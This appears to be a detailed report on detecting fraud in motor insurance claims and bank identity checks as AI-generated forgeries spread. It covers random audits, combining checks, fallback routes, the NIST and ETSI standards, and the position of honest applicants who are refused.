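It also makes recall impossible to measure. An insurer may report that its model flags 90% of known frauds, but that figure leaves out the 295 exaggerated claims that nobody investigated. Worse, if the insurer treats every uninvestigated claim as honest, it trains the model on those 295 as examples of honest behaviour.

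Fraudsters change their methods too, which can quickly make a model trained on old cases obsolete. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who attack financial models often use ordinary channels, without breaking into anything. They can also exploit retraining by feeding the model misleading examples. A fraud ring might file small claims that nobody investigates, so that the insurer's next model learns to treat similar claims as safe.

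A threshold can become outdated even if fraudsters' methods stay the same. If the share of false claims doubled from 5% to 10%, a claim that the old model scored at 3% would have about a 6% chance of being false. The insurer should then send an engineer to claims scoring just over 3%, but unless somebody notices the change, it will keep sending one only to claims scoring at least 6.2%.

The hardest case for these models is a driver who adds £600 to a genuine £1,800 repair. He has one policy, his own phone and his own bank account, and he has never claimed before. Comparing repair prices might flag the claim, but £2,400 may be a normal price for repairing a crushed door. Cheap forgery especially tempts people like him, so the fraud that leaves the weakest pattern is also the most likely to grow.

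### Which patterns can AI fake?

AI can easily remove the signs of copying. A forger who once sent the same photograph to six insurers can now generate photographs of six different dented doors, each with an invoice in a different layout. Software can also spread the applications over several weeks and write a different account of each accident. Any supporting history the applicant supplies, such as old emails, a business website or years of social media posts, may also be synthetic.

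History in the institution's own records is harder to fabricate. An image generator can't change the date an insurer sold a policy. A ring can still prepare by buying policies and waiting, and AI agents could do the routine work of keeping many accounts active, but they can't shorten the wait or avoid the premiums. In an invented example, a ring that holds 40 policies at £500 a year for two years pays £40,000 before its first claim, half of what it would collect from 40 successful claims of £2,000. Criminals can avoid that cost by buying or hijacking accounts that honest people have used for years, so an old account is only moderate evidence of honesty.

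Payments and accomplices are also difficult to fake, because money has to reach a real account and a garage has to exist when the engineer visits. Device evidence is less reliable, because a dishonest app can invent a new phone for every application. Attestation would make that harder, but single-use certificates like the Pixel 10's also hide the reuse of a phone.

### Random audits

Insurers can address missing labels by investigating some claims that nobody suspects. In a random audit, every claim has a known chance of selection, and investigators check each selected claim thoroughly, whatever its score. If the insurer in the example above audited 5% of its 10,000 claims, it would expect to find 25 false ones, 15 of them exaggerated. It would learn that exaggeration makes up about 60% of fraud, which its targeted investigations had hidden.

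Random audits provide this knowledge but catch fewer frauds. The 500 targeted investigations found 155 frauds, while 500 random audits would be expected to find 25. An insurer can compromise by auditing high-scoring claims more often, as long as every claim has some chance of selection. To estimate total fraud, it counts an audited claim that had a 10% chance of selection as ten claims, and one that had a 2% chance as fifty.

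Audits can also deter fraud, because even a flawless forger can't rule out a visit from an engineer. If a fraudster gains *G* when nobody audits the claim, loses *F* when somebody does, and faces an audit with probability *p*, the expected profit is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pF*.

Fraud loses money on average when *p* exceeds *G* / (*G* + *F*). With a gain of £2,000 and a loss of £8,000, the insurer must audit more than 20% of claims. For the driver who adds £600 and risks losing his genuine £1,800, the threshold is 25%, the same as the detection rate calculated earlier for a free forgery.

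The formula assumes that audits always find fraud and that claimants know how likely an audit is. If audits found only 80% of frauds, the required audit rate would rise from 20% to 25%. Even if audits found every fraud, at an audit rate of 5% the loss from being caught would have to be at least £38,000 to deter a £2,000 fraud, which is implausible for somebody who expects only a rejected claim and a higher premium.

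A ring faces much worse odds than an individual. If the insurer audits 5% of claims at random, a ring that files 40 claims will have at least one audited with probability

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

If a random audit exposes one claim in a ring of 40, that gives the network model the known fraud it needs to find the other 39. Random audits and network models therefore work well together against rings, but catching opportunists depends mostly on the audits.

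### Would an insurer keep auditing?

The economist Robert Townsend analysed a version of this problem in his 1979 paper *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In his model, one person knows an outcome, such as the size of a loss, and the other can learn it only by paying for a check. If checks can't be random, the best contract requires a check for every report beyond some threshold and makes a fixed payment for the rest. The payment has to be fixed because, if it rose with the reported loss, everyone would report the largest loss that avoided a check. Zurich's promise to pay invoices below £2,500 on the day they arrive lacks this protection, since a driver with an £1,800 repair receives more by submitting an invoice for £2,400. Townsend also showed that random checks can do better than this threshold rule.

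His contracts depend on the insurer carrying out the checks it promised. Suppose it audits just over 20% of 10,000 claims, at £100 per audit, and this deters all fraud. It has spent about £200,000 and caught nobody, so a manager who looks only at the results will want to cut the budget. Once claimants notice the cut, fraud becomes profitable again.

Pierre Picard examined this difficulty in *Auditing claims in the insurance market with fraud* (1996). In a simple version, the insurer audits only if it expects to save at least as much as the audit costs. If an audit costs £100 and exposing a false claim saves £2,000, audits break even when 5% of claims are false. Fraud therefore settles at about 5% and audits at 20%, the rate at which committing fraud only just breaks even. In this model, a heavier penalty would let the insurer deter people with fewer audits, but the share of false claims would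 stay at 5%.

Picard proposes a common agency that pays for audits on behalf of all insurers, so that no single company saves money by stopping. The British and Australian bodies that already pool fraud data would be natural candidates. An insurer also has a reason to keep auditing when audits catch nobody, because without the labels they produce, it can't tell whether fraud has fallen or its model has stopped finding it.

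## How should the checks be combined?

Random audits tell an insurer how much fraud its checks miss, but it still has to decide which checks to run on which claims, and in what order. The five kinds differ in what they establish, and also in what an attacker needs in order to defeat them. (The prices are illustrative.)

| Check | What it establishes | What an attacker must control | How it ages as generators improve | Cost and delay | Whom it excludes |
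|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery detection | The file has, or lacks, known traces of generation or editing | The file, and a detector to practise on | Badly; each new generator may need new training data | Pennies; seconds | People who tidied or re-photographed an honest picture |
| Challenge-response | Somebody, or some software, answered an unpredictable request in time | A fast enough generator, or a willing victim | Badly, unless the answer needs a secret key | Half a minute for a selfie, ten minutes for a directed video | People who can't move, see or speak as asked |
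| Device attestation | Approved hardware and software produced the data | The operating system, a leaked key, or the scene in front of the lens | Hardly at all; leaked keys and unpatched flaws weaken it instead | Pennies; seconds | Owners of old or unsupported phones |
| Out-of-band check | A source the submitter didn't supply confirms the fact | The source, or the route to it | Slowly; inventing a plausible firm gets cheaper | £5 for a call, £100 for a visit; hours to days | People with missing or outdated records |
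| Statistical model | The claim resembles or connects to other suspicious claims | Enough phones, accounts and accomplices to avoid repetition | Written content loses value; links between claims keep more of it | Pennies; seconds, plus any investigation | People who share an address, phone or garage with fraudsters |

Forgery detection, challenges and attestation all examine something the submitter controls, while a call to the garage or a model that draws on the insurer's own records does not. When combining checks, this difference matters more than each check's individual accuracy because it largely determines which checks will fail together.

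### Layers multiply only if they fail separately

Suppose a bank runs three checks through an applicant's phone, and each passes 10% of fakes. If they fail independently, the chance that a fake passes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that in 5% of attacks the fraudster has a compromised phone that defeats all three at once. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%, some fifty times worse. This is a common-cause failure, and almost all of the 5.1% comes from it.

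A fourth check on the same phone would barely help. If it also passed 10% of fakes, the share of fakes that pass every check would fall from 5.10% to 5.01%. If the bank instead posted a code to an address from official records, and one fraudster in ten could get the letter whatever phone they used, the share would fall to 0.51%. The 5% also depends on what attackers choose to do, so it can change quickly. If half of all attackers bought a tool that compromises phones, the three phone checks together would pass just over 50% of fakes.

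Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the general rule for two checks, A and B. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a check misses a particular attack *x*, and let *Q* be its average miss rate over all attacks. Then

P(both miss) = *Q*ᴬ × *Q*ᴮ + cov(θᴬ, θᴮ).

The covariance term is positive when attacks that tend to get past one check also tend to get past the other, and negative when each check tends to catch the attacks that the other misses. In an invented example, half of all attacks use injected video and half use printed fakes. Every check below misses 10% of attacks on average, and the two checks in a pair fail independently within each type of attack.

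| Pair of checks | First check misses (injected / printed) | Second check misses (injected / printed) | Both miss, even mix | Both miss, attacker's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weakness | 18% / 2% | 18% / 2% | 1.64% | 3.24% |
| No particular weakness | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Opposite weaknesses | 18% / 2% | 2% / 18% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

The pair with opposite weaknesses does nearly three times better than independent checks would, and an attacker gains nothing by switching methods. A bank can't choose such a pair from average error rates, since all the checks in the table have the same average. Littlewood and Strigini, writing about software that detects network intruders, therefore recommend measuring performance separately for each type of attack.

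Buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee much separation either. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had people independently write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. The four AI models that judged Tan and colleagues' photographs also tended to make mistakes on the same items.

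Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, a review of how people verify images and video, suggest grouping signals that share training data, an issuer or a vulnerability, and not counting several signals from one group as several witnesses. They also propose a stress test: remove or compromise one shared dependency and see how much of the conclusion survives. For the two running cases, the test might look like this:

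| Event | Checks it can defeat together | What can still expose the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody compromises the phone | Document capture, live selfie and motion data, plus attestation if it misses the compromise | A posted code; a call to the garage |
| A fraudster coaches a real customer | Face match, live request, passport chip, attestation | A notice that names the action; a delay before money leaves |
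| The garage joins the fraud | The invoice and the call to confirm it | An engineer's visit; links between claims |
| A signature scheme breaks | Passport chips, attestation, signed photographs | A visit in person |
| An employee takes a bribe | Every check the employee can override | A second employee, chosen at random; audits |

Suspicious signs can share a cause too. The German insurers' association (GDV) says in *When images lie* that one odd detail doesn't prove fraud, but that several inconsistencies together form a reliable pattern. The pattern is reliable only if the inconsistencies arise separately. When an honest driver sends a photograph through a messaging app, the app may change the file's date, strip its camera details and recompress it, which gives the insurer three inconsistencies with one innocent cause.

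Genuine applicants also have to pass every check. If three checks each refuse 3% of them independently, the bank refuses 1 − 0.97³, or 8.7%. If the same people fail all three, perhaps because they have old phones, the bank refuses only 3%, but those people have no way to be accepted.

A bank can avoid many of these refusals by following some failed checks with another check instead of a rejection. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* proposes this for phone motion. A low motion score can trigger further checks, but a high one can't override a failed face match. Applicants who fail then need another way to verify their identity, which fraudsters can also use.

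### Attackers take the weakest route

Several checks can multiply protection if everyone must pass all of them, but not if people can choose between them, because an attacker will choose the easiest. Suppose a bank's main route passes 0.1% of fakes and its fallback passes 20%. Against an informed attacker, the bank's false acceptance rate is 20%, even if only 2% of honest customers ever need the fallback. A manager who weighted the two rates by honest traffic would get about 0.5% and underestimate the risk.

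The US government runs a marketplace where people buy private health insurance, often with a subsidy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tried to insure invented people through it. Bagdoyan (2025), in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, describes the first four attempts, in October 2024. GAO made two of them on the website, where an identity check stopped both. GAO then submitted forged identity documents, and the marketplace let both applications continue.

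The other two applied by telephone through insurance brokers, and nobody asked for proof of identity. The brokers' software flagged their Social Security numbers, which the government had never issued, but the brokers rang the marketplace's call centre without the applicants on the line and got the applications through. All four invented people received subsidised cover, which cost the government about $2,350 a month in total. GAO then sought cover for 20 invented people for 2025, and 18 still had it that September. As Bagdoyan says, these results can't be generalised to all enrolments. But in the two website cases the main check worked, and the applicants still got cover.

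Brokers are partly insiders, since they can act for customers and earn commission on enrolments. GAO found at least 160,000 applications for 2024 with probable unauthorised changes, which it defined as three or more agents or brokers acting on one application for the same start date. In July 2024 the marketplace began requiring a three-way call with the customer before a new broker could take over an enrolment. People GAO interviewed doubted that this would work, because the call centre might ask only for details such as a name and date of birth, and a broker might avoid the call by filing a new application. Revell and DiMella (2026) report in *Obamacare exchange flaw exposed Americans to unexpected health plan switches, watchdog finds* that GAO later also found the exchange had lacked safeguards against unauthorised changes.

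Account recovery is a fallback for people who have lost their normal way in, so it often accepts less evidence. Enterprise Security Tech reports that attackers took over 20,225 Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that Meta, Instagram's owner, had built for locked-out users. The tool sent password reset links without properly checking that the email address belonged to the account. An attacker could supply their own address and use the link to change the password, though opening it proved only that they could read their own email. Accounts with two-factor authentication were better protected, because a new password alone wasn't enough to log in. Meta found the flaw on 31 May 2026. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that attackers had abused it for months.

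Outages also create fallbacks. Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025) describes the procedure that Clorox says it gave Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk. Employees who needed a new password were supposed to use a verification tool. If the tool wasn't available, the help desk would ask for the employee's user name and their manager's name, which many colleagues would know.

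Clorox alleges that staff skipped even those questions before a damaging cyberattack in 2023. *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (Insurance Journal, 2025) quotes a call transcript in which the agent tells the caller, "let me provide the password to you". Cognizant says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it performed them reasonably. No court has decided who is right, but a judge let most of the $380 million suit go ahead in March 2026 (Atkins, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*, 2026). Even if staff had followed the procedure, an attacker who could wait for an outage or cause one would have faced a much easier test. A safer rule for outages is to postpone the reset or restore only very limited access until the tool is back.

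Manual review can be a weak point if the reviewer has less information than the software had. Temoshok and colleagues recommend offering people who fail automated fraud checks a "trusted referee", an employee trained to handle exceptions. The referee must receive a summary of those failures. Otherwise, a fraudster whom the software caught using a virtual camera could try again with a referee who doesn't know about it. Referees must also learn to recognise signs of coercion, such as distress or confusion.

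NIST's rules also require controls against collusion wherever staff can intervene in a decision. If one employee can override every check, the false acceptance rate is 100% for anyone who can bribe that employee. Requiring a second approval helps if the system picks the second employee at random. If one employee in 100 is corrupt, a case approved by a bribed employee has about a 1% chance of reaching another corrupt one. Letting the first employee choose the second largely removes that protection.

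A fallback may be slower or more expensive than the main route, but it shouldn't be easier to fool. A branch visit meets that standard better than an uploaded photograph of the document the main route just rejected.

### Six design rules

An institution should first list what it assumes the submitter controls. For the motor claim, the list might include the photographs, the phone that took them, the invoice, and every telephone number the driver supplied. It might leave out the insurer's own records and the garage's staff. Any claim of soundness rests on the assumptions in this list, and without it nobody can tell whether two checks would fail together. Temoshok and colleagues warn that every type of remote identity proofing is in some way vulnerable to injected media, so a bank should probably put the camera feed on its list.

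At least one fact needed for approval should come from outside that list. Otherwise, an attacker who controls everything on it can pass any number of checks. This is why the posted code in the example above did more than another phone check would have. Meta's recovery tool did not require any such outside fact.

The effort spent on checking should match the possible loss. Jia and colleagues argue that the evidence an institution requires should become stronger as the consequences of an error grow. A weak signal may justify a closer look but not a public accusation. Institutions should judge the possible loss by the total a fraudster could take, not the size of one payment. If an insurer pays £400 claims with few questions, a fraud ring can submit 40 of them, so the insurer should also limit how many quick payments it makes to one policy or bank account.

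Irreversible payments need a delay or a cap. Some of the best evidence arrives late, such as a complaint from the person whose name the fraudster used, and it is much less useful once the money has gone. In GAO's first test, three of the four invented applicants received requests for supporting documents. But they had applied so late in the year that every deadline fell after the insurance had ended, so the requests could never have stopped a payment. A cap reduces what a fraudster gains from a successful forgery, even when nobody discovers the fraud.

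Keeping the evidence lets an institution correct decisions later, when a manufacturer revokes a key or a new detector recognises the output of last year's generator. Jia and colleagues recommend recording when each check ran, which version of the method it used, how well calibrated it was, and the status of any credential. The record should also distinguish a photograph that never had a signature from one whose signature has since become invalid. When a referee handles a case, NIST's rules require a record of why a referee was used, what evidence the applicant showed, and the reasons for any refusal. These files are sensitive, so they need a deletion date.

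Finally, the institution should test the whole system with invented fraud, as GAO did, because a tester knows which applications are false. Temoshok and colleagues recommend periodic independent tests of this kind. The tests should cover the call centre, the brokers and the recovery process as well as the app, and testers should be free to switch routes when one fails.

Insurers can also use invented frauds to estimate what share of fraud they catch, which counts of detected fraud don't show. If an insurer catches a quarter of the invented frauds and has detected 100 real ones among 10,000 claims, it has probably received about 400 real ones in total. This works only if the invented frauds are about as hard to catch as the real ones.

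### The motor claim

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 5% are false. It asks for photographs through its app, signed if the phone supports it, and runs forgery detection and a statistical model. Together these automatic checks flag 60% of false claims and 5% of honest ones. Of the 775 flagged claims, 39% are false, compared with 2.2% of the other 9,225.

The insurer can also phone the garage, which costs £5 and exposes half of the remaining false claims, or send an engineer, which costs £100 and exposes 90% of them. All these figures are invented. This example assumes that fraud is equally common at every size of claim, that honest garages always confirm genuine invoices, and that the call and the visit fail independently. A check is worth making if it saves more on average than it costs.

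| Claim | Automatic checks | Average saving from a £5 call | Average saving from a £100 visit, if the garage confirms | Best course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £400 | Clear | £4.34 | £3.95 | Pay at once |
| £400 | Flagged | £77 | £86 | Call, then pay |
| £1,800 | Clear | £20 | £18 | Call, then pay |
| £1,800 | Flagged | £348 | £389 | Call, then visit |
| £15,000 | Clear | £163 | £148 | Call, then visit |
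| £15,000 | Flagged | £2,903 | £3,240 | Call, then visit |

For the driver with the crushed door and the £1,800 invoice, the insurer calls the garage and pays if nothing looks wrong. It inspects a £15,000 claim even when the photographs are perfect, every automatic check is clear and the garage confirms the bill, because about 1.1% of such claims are still false. An inspection that catches 90% of those false claims saves an average of £148 per claim inspected. Subtracting the £100 cost of the inspection leaves £48 to weigh against the claimant's time and the wait. The insurer could shorten the wait by paying for a hire car straight away and holding back only the repair money.

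At £400, the insurer should pay clear claims without a phone call. If all 10,000 claims were for £400, ringing the garage about every clear one would cost about £46,000 and save £40,000. Without the calls, the insurer would knowingly pay 200 false claims. The result is close, though, because if 6% of claims were false instead of 5%, a call would save £5.23 on average and would be worth making.

Neither a call nor a visit suits a flagged £400 claim well, but a live video could serve as an intermediate check. If an adjuster can direct the video for £15 and expose 60% of false claims, it saves £58 on a flagged claim that the garage has confirmed.

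### The new bank account

The bank's applicants send a driving licence and a selfie. Suppose a query to the licensing agency has removed the invented people, leaving 9,800 honest applicants and 200 impersonators with stolen details. As in the earlier example, the bank's app checks the phone's attestation, captures the licence live, and asks for a random movement during the selfie. Together, these three checks pass 5.1% of fakes and refuse 8.7% of honest people, which sends about 850 honest applicants to the fallback.

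The bank has two decisions to make. The fallback can be an uploaded photograph of the licence, which passes 20% of fakes, or a branch visit, which passes 2% and costs £15. The bank can also cap transfers at £250 until the customer enters a code from a letter, which costs £1 and goes to the address in the agency's records. One impersonator in ten manages to get the letter. An uncapped fraudulent account costs the bank £2,000, all of which goes to the fraudster. (These figures are invented too.)

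| Fallback | Cap on transfers | Fraudulent accounts opened | Bank's loss | Fraudster's average gain per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded photo | None | 40 | £80,000 | £400 |
| Uploaded photo | £250 | 40 | £17,000 | £85 |
| Branch visit | None | About 10 | £20,000 | £100 |
| Branch visit | £250 | About 10 | £4,250 | £21 |

Once the bank requires branch visits, the app becomes the weakest route and the impersonators return to it, so the rate falls only to 5.1%, not 2%. The cap is better value because it costs about £10,000 in letters and saves £63,000 with the weak fallback or nearly £16,000 with the strong one.

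With the cap in place, the branch visits save £12,750 and cost about £12,800, so a bank that counted only its own money might keep the weak fallback. But the visits also stop fraudsters from opening accounts in about 30 people's names, and a bank's legal duty to identify its customers applies even when transfers are small. If a stolen identity and the work of using it cost a fraudster £50, the average attempt loses money only when the bank uses both branch visits and a cap. Using both should therefore reduce the number of attempts, a commercial benefit the table doesn't include.

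### Fast payment or more inspection?

Insurers that settle claims automatically and investigators who want more inspections would disagree about that £400 row. Zurich promises to pay small invoices on the day they arrive. The case for such speed is that most claimants are honest and need the money, and that a check that costs more than it saves raises everybody's premiums. GDV also says that most customers are honest, but it says that insurers should examine the whole claim and that experienced staff should make the final decision.

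Investigators worry more about the fraud that a lenient rule attracts. The health marketplace, for example, lets people enrol with a Social Security number that is already in use. Officials allow this because a victim of identity theft, or someone whose number a clerk had mistyped, might otherwise be unable to get insurance. GAO's investigators found one number that had been used in 2023 for more than 125 policies, which together provided over 71 years of subsidised cover. The officials' reason justifies a second enrolment under one number but hardly more than 100, so the marketplace could have accepted the first few and required documents for the rest.

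Stricter enforcement can go wrong too. *After Booting 760K People From ACA Plans, Trump Administration Has Added Some* (Appleby, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the US government had removed 760,000 people from marketplace plans in a campaign against fraud, and had then reinstated some of them. The government gave few details of how it chose whom to remove. A mistaken cancellation can do an honest person far more harm than a phone call before enrolment would have.

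The investigators are right that an insurer can't know the fraud rate among small claims it pays at once without checking some of them, though a precise estimate isn't worth paying for, as the advocates of speed argue. Suppose the insurer spends £30,000 visiting 300 of these claims, chosen at random, and finds that six were false. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 4.3%. Calling the garage to check a claim pays for itself once 2.5% of claims are false, so the audit wouldn't settle whether to call, but near that rate the insurer loses little by choosing wrongly. If the rate rose to 10%, the same audit would easily detect it, because it would turn up about 30 false claims. At that rate, each £5 call would save £20 on average.

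## What errors do the rules allow, and what protects honest people who are refused?

An insurer can decide how many false £400 claims it is willing to pay. Companies that check identities have less freedom, because published standards limit some of their errors. The most specific limits come from guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues, which NIST issued in July 2025 for US federal agencies and the services that check identities for them. Other organisations can adopt the guidelines voluntarily.

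### What NIST requires

NIST (2025) lists controls against injection attacks and forged media among the main changes since its 2017 edition. A provider must now look for signs that a picture didn't come from a genuine camera, such as a virtual camera, an emulator (software that imitates a phone) or a jailbroken phone (one with the manufacturer's restrictions removed). It must also analyse everything an applicant submits for traces of forgery.

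In a live video session, staff must add random requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. FaceFusion handled that kind of request well in Firc and colleagues' experiment, so staff would do better to vary what they ask. Device attestation is only recommended, so people whose phones can't supply it aren't excluded.

Temoshok and colleagues set numerical limits for some checks but not others:

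| Check | Fakes or impostors it may pass | Honest people it may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a selfie with one portrait | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Detecting masks, screens and other presentation attacks | Under 7% | No limit |
| Judging whether a document is genuine | 10% | 10% |
| Searching submitted media for traces of forgery | No limit | No limit |

For the last check, the provider must measure both kinds of error on known forgeries and genuine media. If a client asks, it must say which forgeries it tried and what share it missed. The guidelines don't require the same disclosure for false alarms, so a bank that cares about honest applicants should require it in the contract.

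### What a permitted 10% means

The limit on accepting forged documents is a thousand times looser than the limit on false face matches, and a fraudster can choose which check to attack. Someone who forged a licence with a real person's details and the forger's own portrait would pass the face comparison, the liveness test and a query to the agency's records. Only the document check could catch the forgery, and a check that complies with the rules may pass one forgery in ten. Ten independent attempts would give the forger a 65% chance of at least one success.

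One licence can be enough at the lowest of NIST's three assurance levels. At the second level, an applicant needs either two pieces of evidence or one with a digital signature that the provider can check, such as the one on a passport chip. A second piece helps much less if the same forger made both and the same software examines them.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 is also weaker than it looks, because the tests for it normally compare people who aren't trying to resemble each other. The man in the ABN AMRO case blended his face with his victims' photographs.

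The same limits allow the document check to refuse 1,000 of every 10,000 genuine applicants, and the face comparison to refuse another 90. If the liveness test also refused 5%, the most that the 2025 Rally allowed, the total would reach about 1,540. The document figure excludes people whose licence was too worn or badly lit for the software to process.

A stricter limit would currently be hard to meet, since most of the document products in the Rally accepted too many fakes to meet even the 10% limit. But a pass from a product that only just complies has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, against 110 for the best product in that test. A bank shouldn't rely on a check that weak alone to stop a forged licence. The 10% limits don't apply to cryptographic checks, which is another reason to read the chip where a document has one.

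### Europe tests for injection but sets no number

TS 119 461 (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI, covers companies that check identities for electronic signatures and similar services. It prescribes the procedure in detail but lets each provider set its own error targets, provided they are at least as good as industry best practice.

The applicant must show the identity document on video, not just in a still photograph. The provider must verify at least three security features, including at least two that change appearance as the document moves, as a hologram does. The provider must also film the applicant's face and limit the number of retries. ABN AMRO's app, as press reports describe it, would not have met these requirements.

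Providers must have an accredited laboratory test their defences against injection by the end of 2026, and again at least every two years. The laboratory follows CEN/TS 18099, the European specification that Carta edits. ETSI requires the specification's "Substantial" level for its basic level of proofing and "High" for its higher level.

The injection specification is still provisional. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024) is initially valid for only three years. SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition, includes tests of whether a product recognises genuine users but excludes evaluation of cryptographic hardware, so a good result is no evidence about a phone's attestation key. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a worldwide version, is only a first working draft.

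ETSI says it gives no figure for accepted attacks because best practice can improve quickly. That is fair, since a number fixed today could soon be too lenient. But two providers with very different error rates can both comply, and a buyer has to read each one's published targets to see the difference. NIST's numbers, however generous, at least let a buyer compare products against the same limit.

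The European standard is also stricter about false acceptances than about false rejections. A provider's liveness test and face comparison *must* meet the provider's own targets for false acceptances but only *should* meet its targets for false rejections, so a provider that refused honest users more often than its target allows could still comply.

### What the law asks of banks

Neither standard is a KYC law. In the United States, the Customer Identification Program rule of 2003 requires a bank to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. The bank must also have procedures that let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, using documents, other sources or both. The rule sets no maximum error rate.

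The European Union is replacing differing national rules with a single regulation that applies from July 2027. The European Union's *Article 28 Regulatory technical standards* (2024) gave AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, until 10 July 2026 to send the European Commission detailed rules for adoption. AMLA's *Consultation Paper Draft RTS under Article 28(1)* (2026) covers the information banks must collect and the independent sources they may use to verify it.

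The consultation draft was brief on forgery. Jansen (2026), in *AMLA compliance 2027*, quotes a duty to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that identity documents are authentic. Jansen writes for VerifyPDF, which sells document checks and so gains if banks read that duty broadly.

Banks worry more about which methods they may use. According to Signaturit, a vendor of electronic signatures, the regulation explicitly accepts electronic identities and EU wallets at the two higher levels of assurance, along with identities backed by a qualified electronic signature. ETSI's standard covers identity checks for such signatures, so its injection tests can protect a bank that never runs the tests itself. In its response to the draft, the European Banking Federation (EBF) asked to keep existing remote methods until the wallets and related tools are fully available. The request for more time is reasonable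 because most member states are late with their wallets, but there is less reason to keep a weak method unchanged. The Commission could let banks continue to use remote video and require injection tests for it. ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, already say that video systems used to issue wallets must detect both presentation and injection attacks.

Unlike a fixed percentage, a duty to be "reasonable" can become stricter as forgery gets easier. But a bank may not learn what was reasonable until a regulator investigates a failure.

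### No equivalent for photographs of damage

Insurers don't appear to have a comparable standard for claims evidence. NIST and ETSI cover faces and identity documents, so a product that meets every limit above may still miss a fake dent in a photo of a real car. C2PA specifies how to sign a photograph but sets no limit on the false claims an insurer may accept. Debevoise suggests asking for original files, several angles, or an object in the picture for scale, but gives no error rates for these checks.

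The Financial Conduct Authority's rules require British insurers to handle claims promptly and fairly and not to reject them unreasonably. An insurer could break these rules by relying on a poor detector, but there is no preset limit on false alarms.

A useful standard would need a shared collection of genuine and doctored damage photographs, including small edits with the original background restored. Products should be tested on these photographs through each insurer's own upload system. Insurance Times reports that insurers' processes sometimes strip out the metadata their image checks rely on, so a product that did well in the laboratory could lack the evidence it needs in use.

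### Who gets refused

An average error rate can hide a group that a product serves badly. Temoshok and colleagues therefore say that face comparison may perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for users overall. If the software wrongly refuses 0.6% of all genuine users, it may wrongly refuse at most 0.75% of those in any one group. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and they can't set an easier threshold for one group to even out the results.

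That limit is hard to test. Among 1,000 people, 0.6% is six failures and 0.75% is seven or eight, a difference that chance could easily produce. A laboratory would need to test about 13,000 people from the group to reduce the usual margin of error to the size of the gap, and smaller tests can reveal only larger disparities.

Some systems fail much more often for some groups than for others. If the two age groups in the US government's earlier liveness demonstration were equal in size, the older group's 20% failure rate with active systems would be 38% higher than the average. The US General Services Administration had researchers test five commercial identity products on 3,991 people. Two products treated all groups alike within the margin of error, though one of them still refused about 10.5% of genuine users. Of the other three, one refused Black participants and people with darker skin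 more often.

A comparison by sex, age or skin tone would miss many of the people who struggle to prove their identity. NIST's guidelines list people with disabilities, homeless people, people without a bank account or much credit history, victims of identity theft, and those who have lost their papers in a disaster. Strict security rules can add to the list. Under ETSI's standard, someone whose only identity card has fewer than two features that change with movement can't use it remotely, even if it is genuine.

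### What a refused applicant can do

Temoshok and colleagues require every provider to offer redress for failed checks, delays and stolen accounts. The process must be easy to find and use, and the provider must assess whether it resolves complaints. They only recommend offering a trusted referee, a trained employee who can handle exceptions, so a refused person can complain but may have no access to anyone with the power to approve them.

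A referee can resolve problems that software can't. For example, if a newly married applicant's surname doesn't match the agency's record, the referee can examine the marriage certificate. The provider may also let someone else vouch for the applicant, such as a social worker who knows that a client is homeless. That person must first prove their own identity to at least the same level. Providers must support this option for children.

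The guidelines require providers to prevent unsuccessful applicants from learning which of their details match official records, because a thief could use that information to correct a stolen file one field at a time. An honest applicant who asks what went wrong may therefore get a vague reply. The provider could still explain which documents would help, or discuss the mismatch once a referee has confirmed the applicant's identity.

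Providers can afford to staff referee sessions for refused applicants, but the expense is not trivial. If a provider refused 1,090 of 10,000 honest applicants, as NIST's document and face limits allow, quarter-hour sessions would take about 270 hours. ETSI's requirement for European providers is somewhat different. They must offer at least one route that people with disabilities can use, in line with disability law.

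### When genuine footage is called fake

Fear of forgery can also lead people to reject good evidence. Durkin, director of investigation at Woodgate & Clark, which investigates claims for insurers, worries that genuine claim footage is being dismissed as AI-generated (O'Hanlon, *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, September 2026). One investigator's concern doesn't show how often this happens, but the detection experiments make it plausible. Tan and colleagues' volunteers rejected 38% of real photographs of car damage.

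Mistaking real evidence for fake can favour either side. An insurer may reject a driver's real dashcam video as fake, or a dishonest claimant may say the same of real video that exposes them. Insurance Times describes an emerging risk of claimants alleging that insurers' digital evidence is AI-made.

Even before video generators were any good, people claimed that footage used against them was fake. Clyde & Co's *Food delivery driver's fake dog bite claim lands him bill for £5,000* (2023) describes a delivery driver, Dore, who claimed that a dog had given him deep scratches. CCTV showed the dog greeting him with its tail wagging, and Dore said somebody had doctored the footage. The judge found him "fundamentally dishonest" and ordered him to pay £4,788.90 in costs. Clyde & Co acted for the dog owners' insurer, so this is the winning side's account.

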